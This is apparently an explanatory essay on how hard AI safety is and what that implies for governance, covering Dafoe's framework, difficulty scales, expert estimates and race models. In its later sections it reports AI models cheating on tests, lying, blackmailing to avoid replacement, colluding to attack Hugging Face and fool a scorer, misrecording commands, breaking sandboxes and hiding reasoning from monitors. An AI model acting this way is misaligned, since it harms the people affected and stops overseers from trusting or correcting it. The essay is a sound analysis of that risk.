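# How Hard AI Safety Is, and What That Difficulty Implies for Governance

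## The question as Dafoe's 2018 agenda posed it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the technical work of building AI systems that do not cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. AI governance is the set of norms, laws and institutions under which people build and use AI. How hard the technical work is matters a good deal for governance. If safety takes little effort, companies and governments may achieve enough of it under existing arrangements. If it takes a lot, or if developers must do the work at a time when pausing for it means losing to a rival, the world may need new rules and institutions.

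*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, states this question with unusual precision. Version 1.0 is dated 27 August 2018. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He has since moved to industry, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later introduced him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

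The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe explains by comparison with building a new city. Research on the "technical landscape" is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on "AI politics" deals with the residents, developers and businesses who want different things from the city, and research on "ideal governance" draws up the master plan. The difficulty of safety belongs to the technical landscape. The agenda covers it in under three pages, in section 3.3, but a good part of the plan for ideal governance depends on it.

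### Safety is wider than alignment

Dafoe divides all the work needed for beneficial AI into safety and governance. Safety includes accidents that happen because a system is too dumb, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from Twitter users, or too clever at the wrong thing, as when a boat-racing program collected its reward by driving in circles. It also includes misuse, as well as harms that emerge when many systems and people interact, such as a nuclear balance that shifts faster than governments can adapt.

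Alignment is one part of safety. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, describes it as building AI agents whose goals are the intentions of the person they act for. Most of the later debate about difficulty is about alignment, so it is narrower than the 2018 question. A system that does exactly what its user wants is aligned with that user, but it is still unsafe if the user wants to shut down a power grid. Someone could consistently expect alignment to add 5% to the cost of a system and safety as a whole to add 40%.

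### What goes in and what comes out

In economics a production function relates inputs to output: so much labour and so much land give so much wheat. Dafoe asks for the *safety production function*, the relation between what a developer puts in and the safety that results. Written out with the inputs he names, it is roughly

safety = f(compute, money, talent, evaluation time, constraints on the system, norms and institutions for reporting risk)

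where compute means computing power, and the constraints may limit the system's speed, its generality, its capability or its actuators (the parts through which it acts on the world).

These inputs burden a developer in different ways. A rich company can buy compute and talent, but evaluation time delays the release, and constraints make the product itself worse. Constraints therefore create the *safety-performance trade-off*, which is the capability, speed or usefulness that a developer gives up for a given gain in safety. The last input, norms and institutions, differs from the others because it is itself a form of governance. A company where engineers can report a fault without fear gets more safety from the same budget, so good institutions can reduce some of what a developer must spend or give up for safety.

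Dafoe argues that if the trade-off is modest and political and economic returns to performance are fairly inelastic, safe AI is probably manageable without radical new institutions. If the trade-off is steep or returns are highly elastic, the governance problem becomes much harder and may call for more extreme solutions.

For example, a company that sells translation software might add a safety check that makes the product 10% worse. If customers hardly notice and revenue falls by 2%, the elasticity is 0.2 (2 divided by 10), and economists would call the return inelastic. If customers all want the best translator on the market and revenue falls by 60%, the elasticity is 6, and the return is elastic. The company is likely to keep the check only in the first market, even though the engineering is the same in both.

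The example also suggests some caution about the "or" in Dafoe's conditional, because the share of revenue a developer loses is roughly the performance lost multiplied by the elasticity. A safety measure that reduces performance by 2% in the winner-takes-most market loses the company about 12% of its revenue, while one that reduces it by 30% in the forgiving market loses it about 6%. So a steep trade-off need not be a governance emergency, and a slight one can be serious, depending on how much small differences in performance matter in the market.

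States face the same calculation, with power in place of revenue. Dafoe observes in the 2022 chapter that once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, the 300th warhead adds little. He suspects that AI may be different and that each further advance may continue to bring a large strategic gain. If he is right, the military returns to AI performance will stay elastic for a long time.

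Dafoe singles out returns to *relative* performance as especially troublesome. They define a race in his sense, which is competition with large gains from being ahead. When only relative position counts, competitors can all adopt a safety measure at once without changing their order, but one that adopts it alone may lose the lead. Each developer then has a reason to want a common rule and a reason to break it, which is why so much of the governance discussion concerns agreements and ways of checking them.

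### The classes of difficulty

Dafoe saw a broad range of views, most of them implicit, about how hard safety would be. He sorted them by the cost of safety as a percentage of the system's cost. The table applies his ranges to a hypothetical system that takes $1 billion and two years to develop.

| Difficulty class | Cost of safety, as a share of development cost | In money | In time |
|---|---|---|---|
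| Easy | 1–10% | $10 million to $100 million | one week to ten weeks |
| Medium | 10–100% | $100 million to $1 billion | ten weeks to two years |
| Hard or near impossible | above 100%, perhaps far above | more than $1 billion | more than two years |
| We don't know | no estimate | – | – |

The same work can have different difficulty ratings in the two right-hand columns. A programme of tests that cost $50 million and took eight months would be easy by the money column and medium by the time column. Dafoe says only to use the most appropriate metric. For a company with plenty of capital and a competitor close behind, that is surely time.

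The third class is also very wide, and it includes cases that call for different policies. It covers safety that would take $3 billion and six years, which a group of governments could manage if nobody were racing them. It also covers safety that no amount of money can buy, which would be a reason not to build the system at all.

Dafoe compares this class to building a rocket and spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having made a test launch. He borrows the image from *So Far* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky offers three comparisons. A rocket is harder to build than a bridge because the stresses are far greater, and rockets built with only the care that bridges need explode. A probe to Neptune has to work the first time, because tests on Earth do not reproduce the voyage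 and engineers cannot send a software patch once the antenna has failed. Cryptography is hard because an intelligent opponent searches for flaws the designer missed, as a superhuman system might search for gaps in its own safeguards if something in its design had gone wrong.

These comparisons concern whether anyone can find the errors before they become fatal. None of them includes a cost estimate, and more spending helps find errors only up to a point. Yudkowsky allowed that the problem might prove far easier than it looked, though that would have surprised him. The figure of more than 100% is Dafoe's translation of the argument into his own scale, and it leaves out some of the argument.

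Dafoe's list includes "we don't know" as an answer, and the agenda does not choose among the others. Later writers proposed finer scales of difficulty, but these four answers separate most of the positions people hold.

### Four ways for a problem to be medium

Dafoe gives the most attention to the medium class, which he splits into four views. These views disagree little about the engineering. People who hold them could all accept that making the imaginary system safe will take $400 million and ten months, and still disagree about whether the developer will spend that money and time.

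One view is that it will, because it already has an incentive to. Companies do not want to build bridges that fall down or nuclear plants that melt down, and AI developers have the same reasons to avoid disaster.

A less trusting view is that incentives are wrong today, as oil spills and emissions fraud show they can be, but that a few accidents will correct them through consumer pressure, lawsuits and regulation. Dafoe notes in a footnote that this assumes recoverable accidents are sufficiently likely to happen before any irrecoverable ones.

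Another possibility is muddling through, where incentives never become quite right but people still keep the risk small enough, as they have so far with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

On the pessimistic view, other forces will defeat the effort. Dafoe lists the pull of profit and power, misperception, overconfidence, rationalisation and rival theories of what safety requires. Dafoe returns to the last of these in 2022, asking what happens if AI safety is "highly theory-dependent". If no test settles who is right, each developer can sincerely believe that its own methods are sound and that its rivals are reckless, which gives each an excuse to hurry. The developer most willing to go ahead is also likely to be one that has underestimated the danger, an effect Dafoe calls a winner's curse.

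A company engineer who expects the market to deliver safety and a campaigner who expects catastrophe can agree on what it would take to make AI safe. They disagree about how companies, courts and regulators behave, and about whether the world will get a warning it can survive. Better engineering estimates alone would not settle that. But the pessimistic view also depends partly on technical facts. Dafoe thinks it is most likely to be right if reckless development leaves no visible evidence that it is reckless, and if safety rises steeply over a middle range of effort, so that a moderate shortfall loses most of the safety.

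### Two years with the finished system

Dafoe illustrates that steepness with an imagined pessimist, who says the problem would not be hard if we had two years to work on it once the system exists, but will be almost impossible without that time. This is a single estimate of difficulty that depends on timing.

Suppose two safety programmes each need two years of work by the same 200 researchers. In the first, the researchers can work alongside the people building the system, and the product comes out on schedule. In the second, they need the finished system because the faults they are looking for do not appear in anything weaker, so the developer must hold back a very valuable product for two years. The total cost is the same, so the two programmes would look identical in the table above. But in the second case, a developer with a rival six months behind will lose its lead long before the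 work is done, and hiring another 200 researchers may not help much if each step has to wait for the one before.

To illustrate why steepness matters, suppose that three months of work on the finished system gives a 5% chance of making it safe, one year gives 30%, and two years gives 95%. A developer six months ahead would then gain little safety by using its lead. Two years would very likely be enough, but perhaps no single company could take that long. An agreement among competitors could provide the time needed after the system is finished, while a larger safety budget could not. Later proposals to pace AI development are largely attempts to secure this time.

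Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compares a careful project to build an AGI (an AI with general abilities) with one that cuts every corner. He proposes that the careful project will need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, counted in serial time (steps that must follow one another). For the two-year system, that means at least one more year, which by itself would fall in Dafoe's medium class, although Dafoe cites Yudkowsky for the hardest one. The estimate and the citation are compatible because the figure is a minimum, and the careful project need only have a better than one-in-four chance of success. But the class depends heavily on how reliable the system must be. Dafoe's easy class requires "high reliability", and an estimate of the extra time needed for safety means little unless it specifies the level of safety.

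### What the agenda left open

Dafoe ends the section by asking whether people will correctly diagnose what sufficient safety requires, in development and in deployment, whether they will be able to agree on a common safety policy, and whether they will be able to verify that others comply with it. A governance scheme can fail at any of these stages, even if the cost of safety is low. Two governments might agree that a precaution costs only 3% and still refuse to adopt it, because neither can see whether the other has done so.

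His example concerns verification. If engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, outsiders could inspect the objectives without learning how the machine works. Non-experts could judge those objectives politically, and an inspection would leak fewer technical secrets to a competitor. A treaty might therefore depend on the technical question of whether such a separation is possible.

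Dafoe then names four arrangements that could depend on the character of the safety problem: incentives and protections for whistleblowers, a place for AI scientists in decision making, technical verification of some properties of systems, and explicit negotiation over a system's goals. He does not say which finding would call for which arrangement, but the links are fairly easy to infer. Whistleblowers matter most if only people inside the company can see the danger. Scientists need a role in decisions if judging safety takes expertise that officials lack. Technical verification requires properties that an inspector can measure, and negotiating over a system's goals makes sense only if its builders can write those goals down and make the system follow them.

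## Estimates of how hard safety is

Dafoe's classes measure difficulty by cost. In the later debate about whether safety is hard, people often mean something else by difficulty. They may mean total effort, counted in people and years, or time, especially for work that must wait until the system exists. They may also be asking whether developers can see failures and correct them, or whether the world would survive the first serious one.

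A problem can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. Making airliners safe took enormous effort, but nobody overlooks a crash, and the industry survives and learns from it. Replacing asbestos took far less ingenuity, but the diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure, so builders kept installing it long after the harm had begun.

### Two attempts at a scale

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted a graph of opinion about how hard alignment will be. Its scale runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP, open since 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. According to the summary of his accompanying thread in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), nobody knows where on this scale the true difficulty lies, so researchers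 should start with the easier cases and work towards the harder ones, and each advance will make AI safe in a few more of the possible scenarios.

The labels on Olah's scale suggest total effort, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates in person-years. The estimates are rough, and language models produced most of them. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took 3.3 to 3.7 million, over a hundred times as much. But mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, and even a generous guess at the final total is 60,000, much closer to steam engines than to Apollo. So the scale measures effort up to Apollo, and beyond that it measures how far the problem depends on an idea nobody has had, which more funding cannot reliably produce.

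The same essay estimates that AI safety work so far amounts to 3,600 to 27,000 person-years and guesses that the job is 10–20% done. A middle figure of 10,000 implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is more than steam engines took and far less than the Apollo program took.

*Ten Levels* bases its scale on techniques instead of historical comparisons. It places a system according to the least sophisticated technique that would be enough to align "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's situation.

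| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without obviously bad goals |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of the system's behaviour |
| 3 | Adding ratings from another AI system (constitutional AI) |
| 4 | Using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone (scalable oversight) |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI also researching better methods of oversight |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal workings (interpretability) |
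| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that does not use deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The essay defines difficulty as the complexity and effort required, but the important breaks in its scale mark where failures become hard to see and, higher up, hard to survive. Above level 3, a system that earns perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to produce what they want to see, so its good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. Above level 7, abilities grow so suddenly that experiments on weaker systems are misleading. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up, says that developers at those levels get only one chance. Effort need not rise at every step, because interpretability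 could turn out to be much easier than scalable oversight, as the 2023 essay acknowledges.

The follow-up adds that the harder it is to make AI safe, the harder it is to check whether it is safe. At the low levels of difficulty, a good score on a truthfulness test may be enough. At the high levels, even long, realistic simulations combined with probes of the model's internals could give false reassurance.

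### An AI researcher that people can check

How hard alignment is also depends on how capable the aligned system has to be. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, sets this requirement fairly low in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike argues that researchers only have to build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. That system can then help them align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Leike also argues that researchers will be able to read and check the system's work because alignment research is their own field.

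Leike is optimistic because of what happened in 2025. Early that year, companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and some of the models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the heavily trained models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. This made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo.

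Anthropic uses automated audits in which one AI model puts another into a tempting situation and tries to make it misbehave, and a third judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better in these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. To address blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic made modest additions to its training, consisting of some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. The measured rate of such behaviour was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

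Others became more hopeful around the same time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. One reason for the wider change of mood is that language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, unlike earlier systems that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds.

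Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once people can no longer do that, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

A reader commenting on Leike's essay pointed out a weakness in handing research over to AIs. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and every program and chart they produce involves small judgements, too many for people to check. Leike suggests having models replicate important results many times, which would catch random errors but be much less effective against shared ones.

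### Failures that people can detect

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, also thinks that current models are fairly well aligned and that an automated researcher is worth building. But his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that success so far is little evidence about the difficult part. If alignment required only training away easily detectable misbehaviour, he would rate its difficulty as "trivial" or "steam engine" on Olah's scale and expect developers to manage it, but he thinks "Apollo" is still quite possible.

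His argument starts from how developers fix a model today. They read what it did, decide whether that was bad, and retrain it. If the model is smarter than its overseers, they may be unable to judge what it did. They must then rely on it having learned to behave well for the right reasons. The failures of 2025 gave developers little practice at checking reasons that a model conceals, because those models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words, made little effort to hide, and misbehaved in scenarios that testers could easily invent.

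Early in 2024 Hubinger had put probabilities on three ways in which this could become catastrophic:

- Training on text alone might produce a misaligned model, to which he gave 5–10%. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models trained this way have continued to act as predictors of text and have not developed goals of their own.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character from among the many that a model can imitate (10–15%). He expects more capable models to imitate real superintelligent systems as they imagine them, where today's imitate the villains of fiction, and such a character could hide much better.
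- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might create an agent with lasting goals of its own (20–25%). Acquiring money and influence helps with most such tasks, so training would reward it. The agent would also have a reason to behave well during training, because that would protect its goals from change.

Hubinger gave no new figures for the last two estimates, so nearly two years of evidence had changed only the smallest of the three. He thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test the largest.

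This argument limits what good results can prove, but it does not show that the hard problems exist. Someone who expected alignment to be easy could accept the argument and still hold that view. Hubinger proposes to get better evidence by deliberately creating misaligned models and studying whether researchers can detect and correct them. He and Leike disagree less than their titles suggest. Leike thinks people can build a trustworthy AI researcher before they meet the hard problems. Hubinger thinks they may have to solve some of those problems to trust it, possibly during a race that leaves them little time.

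### Why MIRI expects extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) rests on five premises. The first is that AI will not stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and easier to enlarge and copy. The second is that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because completing long tasks in an unpredictable world requires persistence. The third is that it will very probably have the wrong goals. The fourth is that with the wrong goals it would be lethal, because people use resources it could use and might switch it off or build a rival. The fifth is that governments can still prevent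 this.

Most of the dispute about technical difficulty concerns the risk that a system will acquire goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a system until it behaves well, but they cannot choose which goals it acquires. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and one result was a taste for sugar, which once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to sweets. MIRI also argues that testing a system with no chance of seizing power cannot show what a more powerful system would do if it had that chance, because the two situations are fundamentally different. Present methods rely on trial and error, but the first failure of a system able to seize power might leave no chance to try again.

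MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one. It thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. According to Transformer, however, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try and could fall to 7% with international coordination and substantial investment.

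The best reply to the argument that developers get only one chance is that they will probably get many. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues in the same article that new models are expensive and improve gradually, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* estimated that three years of work on nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Applying that reduction to MIRI's figure would still leave a risk of about 30%. The reply also works only if lessons from systems that cannot take over still hold for systems that can, and MIRI denies that they do.

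### Steam engines and second chances

Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) applies the objection about second chances to the easy end of Olah's scale. Inventors improved steam engines by building bad ones. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769 without brakes, because no earlier steam machine had needed them, and reportedly drove it into a wall. If a comparable oversight in a superintelligence killed everyone, no one could correct it, so alignment could prove fatal even if it were no harder than the steam engine. A developer might align one model, scale it up, and discover too late that its methods needed a small repair. Or it might know how to do the work but skip it to stay ahead of a competitor. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

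Commenters replied that this misreads the scale. One took "steam engine" to mean the total amount of work, however people go about it, so person-hours could replace the labels. Another said a fair reading of Olah would already count the lack of second chances as part of the difficulty, so a world without them would rank as harder on the scale.

Either reading answers the objection to Olah's graph, but not the worry about policy. In the person-year estimates above, boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the work on steam safety, and they started around 1855, long after engines had come into use. Most of that work could not have been done before the accidents. If AI safety needs the same number of hours, but before the first serious failure, a government cannot tell from the total alone whether it can wait.

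### What the evidence of late 2026 changes

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

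*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Cotra had assumed that they wanted the answers to their test, but they already had a way to get those. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, a recorded command differed from the one the agent had run.

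The incident makes it hard to argue that the progress of 2025 had nearly solved alignment. Leike had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.5, and within seven months hundreds of OpenAI agents were cooperating on something far worse than the old programming cheats. An audit that examines one model at a time might not reveal such behaviour. Because the agents shared long projects, the incident is also closer to Hubinger's worry about lasting goals than the blackmail tests were.

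But the agents were trying to raise a test score, and nothing suggests that they were seeking lasting power. They made little effort to hide from people, and the investigators could read the more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged in under a week. People could see and survive this serious failure, so it does not confirm MIRI's view that the first one will be fatal. Cotra nevertheless considers it more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She warns that later agents could cover their tracks and that the world might not get another warning this clear. A reader asked why OpenAI had not used machines without an internet connection. If that would have been enough, OpenAI failed to take a precaution that was cheap in Dafoe's terms.

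Anthropic's results point the other way. The company ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a rate of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Leike would predict a twelvefold drop like this between closely related models if developers can fix the faults they can measure.

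Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes low failure rates hard to interpret. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the same share held in Anthropic's sandbox, which it may not, a model could behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test, break the rules three times out of four when it did not, and still have a failure rate of only 3%.

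A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, however. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes a more direct measurement, in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of being tested shaped one of the model's choices. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

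A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse rather than better, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because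 of improved training or because they recognise tests.

Leike's "easy mode" may also be starting to end. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and Pogorelec notes that one of them involved a calculation that had been too laborious for physicists to finish. Specialists can still check a calculation like that, so they can still oversee the work. But AISI finds that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Hubinger had listed openly written reasoning as one reason the failures of 2025 were easy to catch. As that reasoning becomes less informative, a low rate of detected misbehaviour will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

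## Whether safety costs performance

Developers may not have to trade performance for safety, because customers want reliable products. A program that deletes their files performs badly by any ordinary standard. If safety is part of performance, companies already compete to supply it.

A 2020 essay by Dafoe on how AI governance work can do good argued that intense competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. A reader objected in the comments that makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because buyers pay for it. In the reader's view, competition does harm only when the danger falls on third parties, so advanced AI would not be a big problem if it threatened only its developers and their customers.

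Dafoe agreed that competition rewards safety when safety helps a company win. He proposed thinking of "safety" as only the part that doesn't also improve performance, because competition neglects that part. A company will fix a coding agent that ruins its customers' work, but it has much less reason to fix one that does excellent work for customers and occasionally damages other people's work.

Dafoe argued that the danger need not fall on outsiders. He defined competitive pressure as the amount by which extra effort raises a competitor's chance of winning. This pressure is low in a lottery or when one side is far ahead, and high when the competitors are level. In a close contest, a developer may rationally accept more danger to itself, much as bidders waste money in an auction where the losers also pay their bids. Another commenter noted that buyers do not always want protection. When Ford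 offered seatbelts as a $27 option, only 2% of its customers bought them.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety developers choose in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race and avoids a disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

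Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D. The second team then has two options:

- Overtaking is worth about s − D, its own chance of a safe win.
- Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).

The rival does better by overtaking when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore cannot raise s above D/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If D/e is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

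With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, its rival could expect a payoff of 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from waiting.

In this model, each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. A small extension, in which each unit of safety lowers performance by k units, illustrates Dafoe's point about steep trade-offs. The team with the highest c − ks now wins, so the second team must set its safety D/k below the leader's to overtake, and the limit becomes s = D/(ke). The table keeps the same lead and enmity.

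| Performance lost per unit of safety (k) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 or less | 1 | 0% |

Since k (the performance lost to safety) and e (the enmity between the teams) are multiplied together, halving either one has the same effect, as would doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues varied the range from which teams randomly draw their capabilities, rather than varying k. The effect is similar, because skimping on safety gains a team relatively little when capabilities differ widely. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster for two fully informed teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance for two teams to 42%.

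Their most surprising result is that teams are safer when they know nobody's capability, including their own. At maximum enmity, two such teams face a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 67% for informed teams. An informed leader has to give up nearly all its safety when its rival is close behind, a pressure that uninformed teams don't face. Later work weakens this result. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

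### What developers do with cheaper safety

In the table above, the leader always gives up 0.4 units of performance for safety, so it becomes safer when each unit of safety requires less performance. A real company might instead give up less performance. If the performance required for each unit of safety halved and the company gave up only 0.2 units, its safety would stay at 0.4 and the chance of disaster at 60%.

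Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues in which a breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance. Companies respond by building more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. Cyclists may ride a little faster in helmets, but they usually keep most of the protection because they are not competing for a prize.

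The effect stops when companies reach a level of performance that they cannot practically exceed. They can no longer use safety improvements to push performance further, so additional improvements reduce risk. Small improvements therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as it will go, while more careful companies still have room to speed up. A breakthrough could even increase total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

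*Racing to the Precipice* holds capability fixed, so a team cannot use a safety breakthrough to build something stronger. Its estimate of the benefit from reducing safety's performance penalty is therefore fairly hopeful. *Notes on risk compensation* finds that riskier use can offset the benefits of safety work partly, fully or more than fully. How much of the benefit is lost in practice is an empirical question that depends on whether developers are short of performance or have more than they can sell.

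### Helping the developer that is behind

If a close race is dangerous, it matters whom a government helps. Jensen and colleagues study this with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power spent on each, X_p and X_s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing power, and θ is the steepness of the trade-off. A more powerful system is harder to make safe when θ is positive and easier when θ is negative, the case that the reader who objected to Dafoe might expect. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe.

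Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. At θ = 0, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%. At θ = 1 they do not change, and at θ = 2 they fall by 29%. So cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer when the trade-off is mild and more dangerous when it is steep.

Jensen and colleagues then let one developer be twice as productive as the other and offer computing power at half price. Helping the weaker developer narrows the gap, which can be useful when the trade-off is mild, because both developers are willing to invest in safety and the weaker one no longer has to neglect it to keep up. When the trade-off is steep, narrowing the gap backfires because two closely matched developers both neglect safety to get ahead. Helping the stronger developer is then better, because a bigger lead lets it be careful. When the trade-off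 is steepest, it is best to offer no subsidy.

In this model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can spend freely on safety. This result assumes that developers value performance only for winning. A company that also values performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it after its rivals had given up.

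Helping the more cautious developer is not reliably safer either. If it is only somewhat more cautious than its competitor, a subsidy can lead the competitor to cut back on safety by more than the cautious developer can make up for. Jensen and colleagues found these results by running numerical tests at many settings, and do not claim to have proved them mathematically.

### People playing the race

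These models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The study recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

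A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out all earnings. The probability of this setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

A calculation from these rules shows why a player might copy a rival. Suppose the maximum is 60%, the race lasts nine rounds, and each player makes the same choice in every round. Two safe players can each expect 59 units, and two unsafe players about 27. Against a safe rival, a player who is always unsafe can expect about 49, so being safe is better. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player can expect only about 5 and would do better to be unsafe too. Cheating a little is also very tempting, because one unsafe round in nine is enough to beat an otherwise identical safe player, at a setback risk of under 7%.

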